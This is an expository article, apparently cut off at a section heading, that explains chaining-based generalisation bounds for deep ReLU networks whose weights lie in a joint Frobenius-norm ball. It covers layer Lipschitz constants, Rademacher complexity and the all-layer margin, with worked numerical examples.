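# Chaining-based generalisation bounds for deep neural networks over a Frobenius-norm ball of weights

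## The generalisation gap and the set of networks considered

In statistical learning theory, a generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that limits how far a model's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. Such bounds are hard to obtain for deep neural networks because a large network can fit its training data closely without learning anything that applies to new data. Chaining-based bounds over a Frobenius-norm ball hold simultaneously for every network whose weights have a combined size, measured by the Frobenius norm, within a given limit. The proof handles this infinite set by chaining, which approximates every network in it through a sequence of increasingly fine finite sets.

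### The network, the loss and the gap

A fully connected network turns an input vector x into an output by alternating two operations, multiplication by a matrix of weights and a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry of the result. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, write the output of a network with L layers as

f_W(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} σ(… σ(W_1 x) …)),

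where W stands for all the weight matrices W_1, …, W_L together and σ is the nonlinear function, or activation. The usual choice is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0). Two of its properties matter for the proofs: it maps zero to zero, and it is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that two inputs to it never end up further apart than they started. The letter p denotes the total number of weights, and every input has Euclidean length at most B. A running example will have L = 10 layers and p = 10,000 weights, roughly ten matrices of size 32 × 32, with B = 1.

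The loss ℓ(f_W(x), y) compares the output with the correct answer y. Here it lies between 0 and 1 and is β-Lipschitz in the output, so moving the output by a distance d changes the loss by at most βd. The error count (1 for a wrong classification, 0 for a right one) is not Lipschitz because it jumps from 0 to 1. A common substitute is the ramp loss, which the course chapter *Generalization* (2024) uses. For labels ±1, it equals 1 when the answer is wrong, decreases linearly as the answer becomes more confidently right, and reaches 0 at a chosen margin γ, so β = 1/γ. The ramp loss is never smaller than the error count, so a bound on its expected value also bounds the error rate.

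The training sample consists of n pairs (x_i, y_i), drawn independently from one unknown distribution, which also produces the new data. Sutherland (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, calls this assumption "definitely not always true", but nearly all the theory rests on it. The generalisation gap of a network is then

gap(W) = E ℓ(f_W(x), y) − (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_W(x_i), y_i),

the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the training sample. A network with training loss 0.05 and expected loss 0.12 has a gap of 0.07. A small gap does not make a network good. One that ignores its input and always gives the same answer has a tiny gap and is usually useless. What the gap measures is whether the training loss can be trusted as an estimate of the loss on new data.

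### From one network to many

For a single network chosen before anyone looks at the data, the problem is easy. Its n losses are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and their average is close to their expectation. Hoeffding's inequality makes this exact: the probability that the gap exceeds t is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a failure probability δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

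gap(W) ≤ √(log(1/δ) / (2n)).

With n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.0015. It does not depend on the number of weights or their size.

This argument fails for a trained network because its weights depend on every example in the sample. As Sutherland points out, the network's losses on those examples are therefore no longer independent of one another, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. For example, suppose that fair coin flips decide the labels of ten examples, and that 1,024 networks each answer at random, independently of the others. Each network has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If one does, a procedure that picks the best performer will return a network with training error 0 and true error 1/2. For a single fixed network, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of so large a gap below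 0.7%.

The standard remedy is a uniform deviation bound, a bound on the gap that holds at once for every network in a set, with probability at least 1 − δ. If it holds for all of them, it holds for whichever one training selects, however the selection works. When the set contains N networks, such a bound follows from the union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Allow each network a failure probability of δ/N, and Hoeffding's inequality gives, for all N networks together,

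gap(W) ≤ √((log N + log(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The number of networks enters only through its logarithm. With a million candidates instead of one, the figure of 0.0015 rises to about 0.003.

The drawback is that the bound must cover the worst network in the set, even if no training procedure would ever find it. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, regard this as the main weakness of the approach for deep learning and develop bounds that vary with the trained network. Their theorem still makes the same assumptions, namely that the loss lies in [0, 1] and is β-Lipschitz in the output, and that the weights lie in a Frobenius ball.

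### Two norms and the joint ball

A uniform bound requires a specified set of networks, and the sets considered here limit the size of the weights. Two measures of the size of a matrix recur throughout. The Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is the Euclidean length of the matrix written as a vector. The spectral norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For example, the matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has Frobenius norm √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50 ≈ 7.07. Its spectral norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. Since AᵀA has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25) and eigenvalues 45 and 5, the spectral norm is √45 ≈ 6.71. The vector (1, 1) is stretched by exactly this factor, because it has length √2 and A sends it to (3, 9), which has length √90. The vector (1, −1) goes to (3, −1), a stretch of only √5.

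The two eigenvalues add up to 50, the squared Frobenius norm. The same relationship holds for every matrix, because the Frobenius norm combines the stretches in all directions. The spectral norm is only the greatest stretch, so it is never larger than the Frobenius norm, but it can be much smaller. For example, the 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm about 31.6.

The set of networks in question is the Frobenius ball of radius R, that is, all weight settings with

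‖W_1‖_F² + … + ‖W_L‖_F² ≤ R².

This limit applies to all layers jointly. Many published bounds put a separate limit on each layer, such as ‖W_l‖_F ≤ r for every l, and the two kinds of set are easy to confuse. With R = 10 and L = 10, the joint ball lets one layer reach norm 10 only if all the others are zero, in which case the network outputs only zeros. If all layers have the same norm, each can reach at most R/√L ≈ 3.16. The distinction matters most for the product of the layer norms, which limits how much the network can stretch its input. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, that product is at most (R/√L)^L in the joint ball. With L = 10, this is 100,000 for R = 10 and 1 for R = √10. Separate limits of 10 on each of the ten layers would allow a product of 10 billion.

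Neyshabur and colleagues show that, for ReLU networks, the smallest joint norm among the weights that compute a given function determines the smallest product of layer norms, and vice versa. Multiplying one layer by a positive number c and the next by 1/c leaves the output unchanged. For example, two layers with norms 8 and 2 have a joint norm of √68 ≈ 8.2. Halving the first and doubling the second gives both layers norm 4 and reduces the joint norm to √32 ≈ 5.7, without changing the function. So if the product of a network's L layer norms is at most (R/√L)^L, some set of weights in the joint ball of radius R computes the same function.

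One experiment suggests that training can find such balanced weights. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) reports training a three-layer ReLU network by gradient descent on 1,000 data points, with small steps and small initial weights. The squared Frobenius norms of the layers stayed close to one another, and their ratios approached 1. This is only modest support for the view that the joint ball makes little unnecessary allowance for unbalanced networks, because the network was small and the accompanying theorem covers only the limit of vanishing step size.

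### Why limit the norm at all

The older way to control a set of networks is to count weights. Neyshabur and colleagues recall that, for networks with hard-threshold activations, the VC dimension (the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way) equals the number of weights up to logarithmic factors. Bounds based on the VC dimension need more examples than weights, but many networks used in practice have more weights than training examples. Training also favours some weight settings over others. Weight decay, which is routinely used, adds a multiple of the squared joint Frobenius norm to the training loss and so favours solutions in a small ball.

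For linear predictors whose weight vector has length at most R, *Generalization* derives a complexity term of RB/√n, which does not depend on the number of weights. With R = 10, B = 1 and a million examples, this term equals 0.01 whether the model has a hundred weights or a billion. Neyshabur and colleagues asked whether norms could also replace network size in bounds for deep networks. They found that limiting the joint Frobenius norm gives a bound that does not depend on width but grows exponentially with depth, and they proved that some exponential growth is unavoidable when only the joint norm is limited. Work on norm-based guarantees has continued, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a 2026 review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues, presents this approach as the route to meaningful guarantees when parameters outnumber samples.

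### Infinitely many networks

The Frobenius ball contains infinitely many networks, so log N is infinite and the union bound gives no finite bound. On a computer the number of networks is finite, because each weight is stored in finitely many bits, but it can still be very large. Sutherland considers a network that takes up 100 megabytes. There are 2 to the power of 800 million such networks, and a guarantee with probability one half that training comes within 0.2 of the best achievable loss requires about 28 billion examples. In the running example, 10,000 weights at 32 bits each make log N about 222,000, and a million examples give a bound of 0.33, which is below 1 but far above the gaps one hopes for. The bound is loose because the union bound treats two networks that differ by 0.00001 in a single weight as unrelated, although their losses are almost identical.

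The covering number of a set at scale ε is the fewest balls of radius ε needed to cover it, and its logarithm is the metric entropy. The centres of the balls form a finite net, to which the union bound applies, and every other network lies within ε of some centre. For a ball of radius R in p dimensions, and ε no larger than R, the covering number lies between (R/ε)^p and (3R/ε)^p. Sutherland proves the upper bound by choosing as many points in the ball as possible with all distances between them greater than ε, then comparing volumes. These points form a net, since any point in the ball further than ε from all of them could be added. The balls of radius ε/2 around them do not overlap and all fit inside a ball of radius R + ε/2, so there are at most ((R + ε/2)/(ε/2))^p of them, which is no more than (3R/ε)^p.

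In the running example with R = 10 and ε = 0.01, the metric entropy is at most 10,000 × log 3,000, or about 80,000, and the union bound over the net gives a gap of at most 0.20. Doubling R would add only about 7,000 to the entropy, whereas doubling the number of weights would double it. The bound therefore depends on the parameter count again, and on the norm only through a logarithm. The figure of 0.20 covers only the networks in the net. Extending it to the rest of the ball requires knowing how much the output can change when the weights move by 0.01.

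### Rademacher complexity and symmetrisation

A second tool measures the richness of a set of functions directly on the sample. Attach to each example a random sign s_i, equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half each. The Rademacher complexity of the set is

Rad = E max_W (1/n) Σ s_i ℓ(f_W(x_i), y_i),

where the average runs over the signs and, for an infinite set, a supremum replaces the maximum. It records how well the best function in the set correlates with pure noise. A set with one function has complexity 0, because a fixed list of numbers has no correlation with random signs on average. A set of ±1-valued functions rich enough to reproduce every pattern of signs has complexity 1. For N functions with values in [0, 1], a result known as Massart's lemma, which Jiao and colleagues include among their basic tools, gives at most √(2 log N / n), the same dependence on log N as in the union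 bound.

Symmetrisation is the argument that links this quantity to the generalisation gap. First replace the expected loss by the average loss on a second, imaginary sample of n examples, the "ghost sample". The real and the ghost example with the same index come from the same distribution, so exchanging them at random changes nothing on average, and each exchange amounts to flipping the sign of one difference of losses. Splitting the differences into a real and a ghost part then gives a factor of 2: the expected value of the largest gap in the set is at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity. Replacing one training example moves the largest gap by at most 1/n, and McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's for functions of this kind, turns the statement about averages into one that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every W in the ball:

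gap(W) ≤ 2 E Rad + √(log(1/δ) / (2n)).

The second term is exactly the bound for a single fixed network. Only the first term depends on the size of the set of networks, and chaining bounds that term.

In this literature, "peeling" refers to two unrelated techniques, and Jiao and colleagues use it for both. Dyadic peeling splits a set into shells of doubling radius and applies a bound to each shell, so the final bound depends on where the trained network lies. Layer peeling removes one layer of the network at a time from a Rademacher complexity, and each removal introduces a factor that depends on that layer's norm.

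## How layer Lipschitz constants turn weight changes into output changes

A finite net can stand in for the whole Frobenius ball only if networks with similar weights also give similar outputs. The parameter Lipschitz constant K measures how similar. It is the smallest number such that, for any two weight settings W and W′ in the ball and any input x of length at most B,

‖f_{W′}(x) − f_W(x)‖ ≤ K ‖W′ − W‖_F.

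The loss is β-Lipschitz in the output, so it changes by at most βK‖W′ − W‖_F. Finding K requires following a change in each layer's weights through all the layers above it.

### Changing one layer at a time

W and W′ may differ in every layer, which makes the difference between their outputs hard to bound in one go. The remedy is to swap the layers one by one. Let H_l be the hybrid network that takes its first l layers from W and the rest from W′. Then H_0 is f_{W′}, H_L is f_W, and

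f_{W′}(x) − f_W(x) = Σ_l [H_{l−1}(x) − H_l(x)],

where l runs from 1 to L. The sum telescopes: every hybrid between the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For example, take two layers that each consist of a single number, with no activation. If the weights change from 3 and 2 to 3.2 and 2.5, the product rises from 6 to 8. Changing the lower layer accounts for 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 of the increase, and changing the upper layer for 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Li and Xu stress that the identity is exact. It involves no derivatives, so it holds however far apart W and W′ are.

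The hybrids H_{l−1} and H_l differ only in layer l. Below it, both use the weights W, so layer l receives the same vector of features h_{l−1}(x) in both (for l = 1, this is the input x itself). The layer multiplies these features by W′_l in one hybrid and by W_l in the other, and the two results differ by at most ‖W′_l − W_l‖ ‖h_{l−1}(x)‖. The layers above can enlarge this difference by no more than their Lipschitz constant, which is at most the product of their spectral norms. Therefore

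‖H_{l−1}(x) − H_l(x)‖ ≤ (Π_{i>l} ‖W′_i‖) · ‖W′_l − W_l‖ · ‖h_{l−1}(x)‖.

The product over the upper layers follows from the activation σ being 1-Lipschitz, since only the matrices can then enlarge the difference. The bound on the features also requires σ(0) = 0. Together the two conditions give ‖σ(z)‖ = ‖σ(z) − σ(0)‖ ≤ ‖z‖, so the features that reach layer l have length at most B Π_{i<l} ‖W_i‖. This bound fails for the logistic function 1/(1 + e^{−z}), which is 1-Lipschitz but equals 1/2 at zero. A layer of 32 such units outputs a vector of length 2.8 even when all its weights are zero. ReLU and tanh satisfy both conditions.

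Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, use the same layer-by-layer replacement for convolutional networks. Their weights lie near an initialisation where every layer has spectral norm 1, whereas the Frobenius ball is centred at zero. If the spectral norms of the changes to the L layers add up to at most D, the product of the layers' spectral norms is at most (1 + D/L)^L, which is less than e^D at any depth (below 149 for D = 5).

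### The constant for the joint ball

Adding the L terms bounds the whole difference, but the bound is loose when applied directly to two distant networks. A hybrid can lie outside the ball, with a joint norm of up to √2 R. If W has most of its norm in the lower layers and W′ in the upper ones, the product in a single term can be up to 2^((L−1)/2) times the largest value possible within the ball, or about 23 times for ten layers.

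Small steps avoid this loss. A ball is convex, so the straight segment from W to W′ never leaves it. Cut the segment into many equal steps and apply the telescoping bound to each one. The two ends of a short step have almost the same layer norms, so a step ΔW that starts at W moves the output by at most

B Σ_l (Π_{i≠l} ‖W_i‖) ‖ΔW_l‖_F,

plus an error proportional to the square of the step length. With N steps, the errors add up to something of order 1/N, which vanishes as N grows. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the norms of the network from the size of the step:

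B √(Σ_l Π_{i≠l} ‖W_i‖²) · ‖ΔW‖_F.

The factor in front of ‖ΔW‖_F bounds how sensitive the output is to the weights near W. The lengths of the steps add up to ‖W′ − W‖_F, so K is at most this factor's largest value in the ball.

Finding that value takes one observation. Write a and b for the squared spectral norms of any two layers. The sum under the square root then has the form Pab + Q(a + b), where P and Q depend only on the other layers. Replacing both a and b by their average leaves a + b unchanged and never lowers ab. The sum is therefore largest when all layers have the same norm. Spectral norms never exceed Frobenius norms, so the squared spectral norms add up to at most R², and each of them is then at most R²/L. There are L terms in the sum, each equal to (R²/L)^(L−1), which gives

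K ≤ B √L (R/√L)^(L−1).

This bound cannot be improved, because a very simple network attains it. Suppose every layer multiplies its input by the number w = R/√L, and the network's input is B. The output is then Bw^L. Lowering every weight by a small amount t moves the weights a distance of t√L and changes the output by about BLw^(L−1)t. The ratio is B√L w^(L−1), which equals the bound. ReLU activations don't affect this example, because all the values are positive. The same example works in a wider network with w in one corner of each matrix and zeros everywhere else, so the bound is tight for ReLU networks of any width.

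In the running example, R = 10 gives R/√L = √10 and K = √10 × (√10)^9 = 100,000. With R = √10, every layer in the extremal chain has weight 1, and K = √10 ≈ 3.16. The outputs of two networks at distance 0.01 can differ by as much as 1,000 in the larger ball, but by only 0.03 in the smaller one. To guarantee that the loss changes by no more than 0.01, a net needs a scale of 0.0000001 in the larger ball and about 0.003 in the smaller. The difference in K affects the final bound much less than these figures suggest, because the bound depends on K only through a logarithm.

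The constant is far larger when each layer's Frobenius norm is limited separately. *Label Differential Privacy via Aggregation* (2023) contains a comparable lemma in which every layer's norm is at most r. Its formula, which also allows for a constant input to every layer, gives a value of about 32 billion for ten layers with r = 10.

### Growth and decay with depth

The formula for K depends on depth mainly through the average squared norm per layer, R²/L. If this average exceeds 1, every additional layer can magnify a change made elsewhere in the network, and K grows exponentially with depth. If it is below 1, every additional layer shrinks the change. If it equals 1, only the factor √L remains. The following values assume B = 1.

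| R²/L | L = 10 | L = 20 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.14 | 0.006 | 0.0000003 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 72 | 3,200 | 170 million |
| 10 | 100,000 | 14 billion | 2 × 10²⁵ |

Each row keeps the average fixed, so R grows with depth. If R instead stays at 10, more layers share the same total, and K peaks at about 370 million near L = 39 before falling back to 10 at L = 100, where R² = L.

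A small K has limited benefit because the outputs shrink too. With L = 10 and R² = 5, K is only 0.14, but no output exceeds 1/32 in size. A ramp loss can reach zero on such a network only if its margin γ is at most 1/32, which makes β at least 32. The product βK, which governs the change in the loss, is then at least 4.5.

Strong enough regularisation can keep a network within the threshold R² ≤ L during training. *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ²-regularized least squares* (Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori, 2025) uses (R/√L)^L, the limit on the product of the layer norms in the joint ball, to bound how far the output can move when the input moves. It then uses the fact that gradient descent with sufficiently small steps never increases the regularised loss, which is the training loss plus (λ/2)‖W‖_F². If the regularised loss starts at C, the squared joint norm can never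 exceed 2C/λ. With C = 1 and ten layers, this guarantees R² ≤ L only if λ is at least 0.2. The paper's main experiments use values of 0.001 or less, and λ = 0.001 guarantees only R² ≤ 2,000. The trained norm may be much smaller, which is a good reason to want a bound that depends on the trained norm itself.

### Rescaling ReLU layers

Rescaling consecutive ReLU layers by c and 1/c does not change the function, because σ(cz) = cσ(z) for any c > 0. It does change the joint norm, and therefore the generalisation bound.

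When every weight in the chain of ten layers is 1, the joint norm is √10, and the ball of that radius has K = 3.16. Multiplying one weight by 10 and the next by 1/10 raises the joint norm to 10.4, and the smallest ball that contains the new weights has K of about 140,000. Part of this increase comes from the rescaled network itself. Its output responds ten times as strongly to a change in the small weight, and the output's overall sensitivity to weight changes near these values rises from 3.16 to 10.4. The rest comes from the other networks that the larger ball includes.

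In the proof in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) use this freedom to rescale all layers to the same spectral norm before analysing the network. This is valid because the rescaling changes neither the function nor the quantities in their bound. For a bound in terms of the joint Frobenius norm, the corresponding step is to give all layers the same Frobenius norm, which minimises the joint norm among whole-layer rescalings that preserve the function. One can do this after training without changing the network's accuracy. It does not work for tanh, which lacks the scaling property.

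### Worst-case products and local constants

Even for balanced weights, K can be far larger than the sensitivity of a particular network. For example, if ten layers are all 32 × 32 identity matrices, each has spectral norm 1, so the factor B√(Σ_l Π_{i≠l} ‖W_i‖²) is 3.16 when B = 1. But each layer also has Frobenius norm √32, so the joint norm is 17.9, and a ball of that radius has K of about 19 million. K is this large because it must hold for every network in the ball, including those that concentrate the same total norm in a single direction.

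Spectral norms remove this source of looseness, but their product can still be much too large. The product is the standard upper bound on how much a network can stretch differences between inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, derives it for networks with fully connected or convolutional layers and 1-Lipschitz activations. A network reaches this bound only if each layer passes on differences in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the two coordinates of its input by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Both layers have spectral norm 10, so the product is 100, yet together they leave positive inputs unchanged. ReLU loosens the bound further because units that are switched off pass no change to the next layer.

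A local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over a small region instead of the whole space. For a smooth function, it equals the largest norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, in that region. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the Clarke Jacobian, which is the set of all limits of Jacobians at nearby points where the derivative exists, together with all their weighted averages. For a ReLU network, each matrix in this set is a product of the weight matrices with diagonal matrices between them. The diagonal entries are 1 for active units, 0 for inactive units, and any value from 0 to 1 for units whose input is exactly zero.

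The method of Shi and colleagues first computes, for every unit, a range that contains its input throughout the region. If the range lies entirely above or below zero, the unit's derivative is known. For the remaining units, the method bounds the possible values above and below by linear functions. It then passes these bounds backwards through the network to obtain an upper bound on the norm of the Jacobian. If time allows, it splits the uncertain units into cases and repeats the calculation. Exact methods based on integer programming handle networks of up to tens of neurons, while this one extends to practical convolutional networks. Shi and colleagues describe bounds from products of layer norms as typically vacuous.

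Evaluating the Jacobian at a sample of data points is easier, but the largest norm found is only a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) pairs this lower bound with the product of spectral norms, which is an upper bound.

Bounding generalisation is harder because a covering net requires comparing networks with different weights, while the constants just described hold the weights fixed. In the telescoping identity, the layers above layer l come from W′, not from the trained network W. Moving from W to W′ changes the norms of those layers and can also switch ReLU units on, so the sensitivity at W may not predict how much the output changes. In the two-layer network w_2 σ(w_1 x) with w_1 = −0.001, w_2 = 100 and x = 1, for example, the hidden unit is off. The output is 0, and small enough changes to either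 weight do not affect it. Raising w_1 by 0.002 turns the unit on. The output is then 0.1 and changes by 100 per unit of further change in w_1.

Li and Xu therefore build the neighbourhood into their definition. Their constant M_{l→L}(W, ε) limits how far the final outputs on the training sample can move when the outputs of layer l move, and it must hold for every W′ whose final outputs lie within ε of those of W. They suggest computing it with verification tools such as those of Shi and colleagues, but those tools vary the input at fixed weights and would have to be extended to cover changes in the upper layers too. In their experiments, Li and Xu instead use the product of the trained layers' spectral norms. They note that this certifies the bound only if the product is at least as large as the true constants throughout the neighbourhood, which its value at the trained weights cannot establish.

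One can also secure a neighbourhood by keeping it small. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro allow each layer to change by a matrix U_l with spectral norm at most ‖W_l‖/L. Each of the other layers can then grow by a factor of at most 1 + 1/L, and all of them together by less than e, so the output moves by at most

eB (Π_i ‖W_i‖) Σ_l ‖U_l‖/‖W_l‖.

For the ten identity matrices with B = 1 and changes of norm 0.1 in every layer, this bound is 2.7. The largest possible change is 1.1^10 − 1, or about 1.6. The bound is close to this maximum but does not cover larger weight changes, so it cannot by itself compare two arbitrary points of the ball.

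### The all-layer margin

Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, avoid the large constant by using an all-layer margin instead of the usual output margin. The output margin on an example is the gap between the classifier's score for the correct label and its highest score for any other label. The all-layer margin measures how much one must disturb the network's internal computation to make it misclassify the example. The disturbance adds to each layer i's output a vector δ_i multiplied by the norm of the layer's input. The all-layer margin m(x, y) is the smallest value of √(Σ_i ‖δ_i‖²) that produces a wrong answer, and it is zero if the answer is already wrong.

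As a function of the weights, the all-layer margin has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 at any depth and any radius, whereas the output's Lipschitz constant is K. To see why, suppose that a disturbance δ makes the network W misclassify x, and that W′ then replaces W. At each layer, the new matrix produces a different result from the same features. Adjusting δ_i by this difference, divided by the length of the features, cancels the effect exactly, so W′ goes through the same internal values as W did and also misclassifies x. The extra disturbance at layer i has length at most ‖W′_i − W_i‖. The all-layer margin of W′ is therefore at most that of W plus √(Σ_i ‖W′_i − W_i‖²), and exchanging W and W′ gives the reverse inequality.

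The chain of ten scalar layers with weight √10 outputs 100,000 on the input 1, and small changes in the weights move this output at a rate of 100,000. A disturbance δ_i has the same effect on this chain as a change in the i-th weight. The smallest disturbance that changes the sign of the output cancels one layer completely, so the all-layer margin is √10.

Because the constant is 1, a net for the whole network can combine separate nets for the layers, and the complexities of the layers add instead of multiplying. Suppose that the metric entropy of layer i at scale ε is at most C_i²/ε². Wei and Ma prove that, with high probability, every network with no training errors has an error rate on new data of at most a constant times

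(Σ_i C_i / √n) · √(average of 1/m(x, y)² over the training sample) · log² n,

plus a term of lower order. Depth has not disappeared from the problem, since a deep network may have small all-layer margins. But the data now decide whether it does, and a network that is stable on its training examples does not pay for unstable ones elsewhere in the set.

Wei and Ma think the all-layer margin is probably hard to compute exactly, but for smooth activations they prove a lower bound on it. The bound's main ingredient for layer l is the length of the incoming features times the norm of the Jacobian of the layers above, divided by the ordinary margin. The feature length and Jacobian norm are the same two factors as in the telescoping bound, now evaluated at the trained network on each example. The lower bound also needs a second, more complicated term to control how fast the Jacobians change nearby,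 as the switched-off ReLU unit illustrates. For ReLU networks, they state the guarantee directly in terms of the all-layer margin.

They also turned the idea into a training method. It disturbs the hidden layers in the direction that most increases the loss, then updates the weights on the disturbed network. With a 16-layer residual network, the error on held-out images fell from 4.15% to 3.42% on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 and from 20.12% to 19.14% on CIFAR-100. Without data augmentation, the CIFAR-100 error fell from 31.94% to 26.09%. Each figure is the best validation error from a single run, so the smaller differences could partly reflect chance. The experiment supports using the margin as a training target, but it does not test how tight the bound is.

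*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) uses a variant of the all-layer margin that measures robustness to transformations of the input. This variant gives a bound on the error of self-training, in which a model learns from labels it has assigned itself.

Other data-dependent approaches do not use a Lipschitz constant for the weights. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, start from how little the loss varies between similar inputs, and their bounds do not depend on the set of networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) divides the input space into regions and combines how the data are spread across them with how the trained network behaves in each. One of its bounds can be computed exactly and is non-vacuous for every ImageNet-scale model evaluated, without changing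 the models, but the bounds can be loose when the regions fit the data badly or the sample is small. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, review work that takes the worst case only over the weights that training visits.

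## Chaining: approximating every network through finer and finer nets

With the constant K, a bound for a finite net extends to the whole Frobenius ball. If every network in the ball lies within ε of the net, moving to the nearest net point changes each loss by at most βKε. The expected loss and the training loss can shift in opposite directions, so the gap changes by at most 2βKε. Together with the union bound, this gives, for every W in the ball,

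gap(W) ≤ √((log N(ε) + log(1/δ)) / (2n)) + 2βKε,

where N(ε) is the covering number at scale ε. In the running example with R = √10 and K = 3.16, a net at scale 0.003 has a metric entropy of at most about 81,000. The union bound contributes 0.20 and the approximation error 0.02, for a total of 0.22.

Both terms are larger than necessary. The union bound ignores the relation between neighbouring net points, and the approximation error is bounded as if all n losses shifted in the same unfavourable direction, although such shifts largely cancel in an average. Chaining reduces both terms by using many nets. Coarse nets capture the large differences between networks, and the fine nets, which have far more points, are used only for the small differences that remain.

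### Sub-Gaussian increments

The argument is simplest for the Rademacher complexity, which controls the gap through symmetrisation. Fix a sample and assign to each network the random number

X_W = (1/√n) Σ s_i ℓ(f_W(x_i), y_i),

where the s_i are the random signs. The Rademacher complexity on this sample is the expected supremum of X_W over the ball, divided by √n. A family of random numbers like this is a random process, and the difference X_W − X_{W′} is an increment. Its typical size is the root-mean-square difference between the two networks' losses,

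d(W, W′) = √((1/n) Σ (ℓ(f_W(x_i), y_i) − ℓ(f_{W′}(x_i), y_i))²).

This distance is never more than 1, because the losses lie between 0 and 1, and never more than βK‖W − W′‖_F.

Increments much larger than d are rare. For a single random sign s and a fixed number a, the average of exp(λsa) is cosh(λa), and comparing the two power series term by term shows that this is at most exp(λ²a²/2). The signs are independent, so the factors for the n examples multiply:

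E exp(λ(X_W − X_{W′})) ≤ exp(λ² d(W, W′)² / 2).

A Gaussian variable with standard deviation d satisfies this with equality, which is why such increments are called sub-Gaussian. Markov's inequality implies that an increment exceeds ud with probability at most exp(−u²/2), which is about 0.0003 for u = 4.

A maximal inequality extends this to many increments at once. Suppose Y_1, …, Y_N are sub-Gaussian with size at most σ. Since the exponential function is convex, and the largest of N positive numbers is at most their sum,

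exp(λ E max Y_i) ≤ E exp(λ max Y_i) ≤ N exp(λ²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by λ bounds the expected maximum by (log N)/λ + λσ²/2. The best choice of λ is √(2 log N)/σ, which gives

E max Y_i ≤ σ √(2 log N).

For a million variables of size 1, the bound is 5.3. If their size is 0.01, it is 0.053. A fine net can therefore have very many points and still add little to the bound, if the increments attached to them are small.

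### Building the chain

*Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the chaining bound for random signs. The proof starts from the list of n zeros, for which X = 0. Every network's list of losses lies within distance 1 of it. For each j = 1, …, J, the proof then uses a net of N_j points at radius 2^(−j). The finer nets need not contain the coarser ones. The points in the nets need not come from networks either, because X is defined for any list of n numbers.

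Let π_j(W) be the point of the j-th net closest to W, with π_0(W) the starting point. Then

X_W = Σ_j [X_{π_j(W)} − X_{π_{j−1}(W)}] + [X_W − X_{π_J(W)}],

where j runs from 1 to J. The sum telescopes, as in the layer-by-layer comparison of networks. It resembles the way a decimal expansion reaches 0.637 through 0.6 and 0.63: each step is about a tenth as long as the one before, and all numbers that begin with 0.63 share the first two steps. Networks with similar losses can share the early links of their chains in the same way.

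By the triangle inequality, the j-th link has length at most 2^(−j) + 2^(−(j−1)) = 3 · 2^(−j). There are infinitely many networks but at most N_j N_{j−1} different links at this level, and N_{j−1} is no larger than N_j. The maximal inequality therefore bounds the expected largest link by

3 · 2^(−j) √(2 log N_j²) = 6 · 2^(−j) √(log N_j).

The last bracket, the remainder, still ranges over infinitely many networks, so the maximal inequality does not apply. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most √n · 2^(−J) whatever the signs are. This is the same crude estimate as for a single net, but here it applies only at the finest scale. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so adding up the links and dividing by √n gives

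Rad ≤ 2^(−J) + (6/√n) Σ_j 2^(−j) √(log N_j).

The improvement from chaining over a single net depends on how fast the entropy grows. Suppose log N(ε) = 1/ε². With one net, the bound is ε + √(2 log N(ε)/n), whose smallest value is 2(2/n)^(1/4). In the chain, √(log N_j) = 2^j, so each scale contributes 6/√n and the total is 2^(−J) + 6J/√n. With n = 1,000,000, the best values are 0.075 for one net and 0.050 for the chain, a modest gain because of the factor 6. With n = 10¹², they are 0.0024 and 0.00011. Li and Xu make the same comparison for bounds specific to a trained network. When the entropy is proportional to 1/ε², one scale gives a rate of n^(−1/4), and many scales give n^(−1/2) up to logarithmic factors.

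The logarithm comes from the number of scales, J, which has to grow in proportion to log n. This happens when Li and colleagues apply chaining to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a limit on how many hidden units each input activates. An earlier bound for these networks grew with the square root of the input dimension. Chaining removes that factor and leaves a power of log n.

### Dudley's integral

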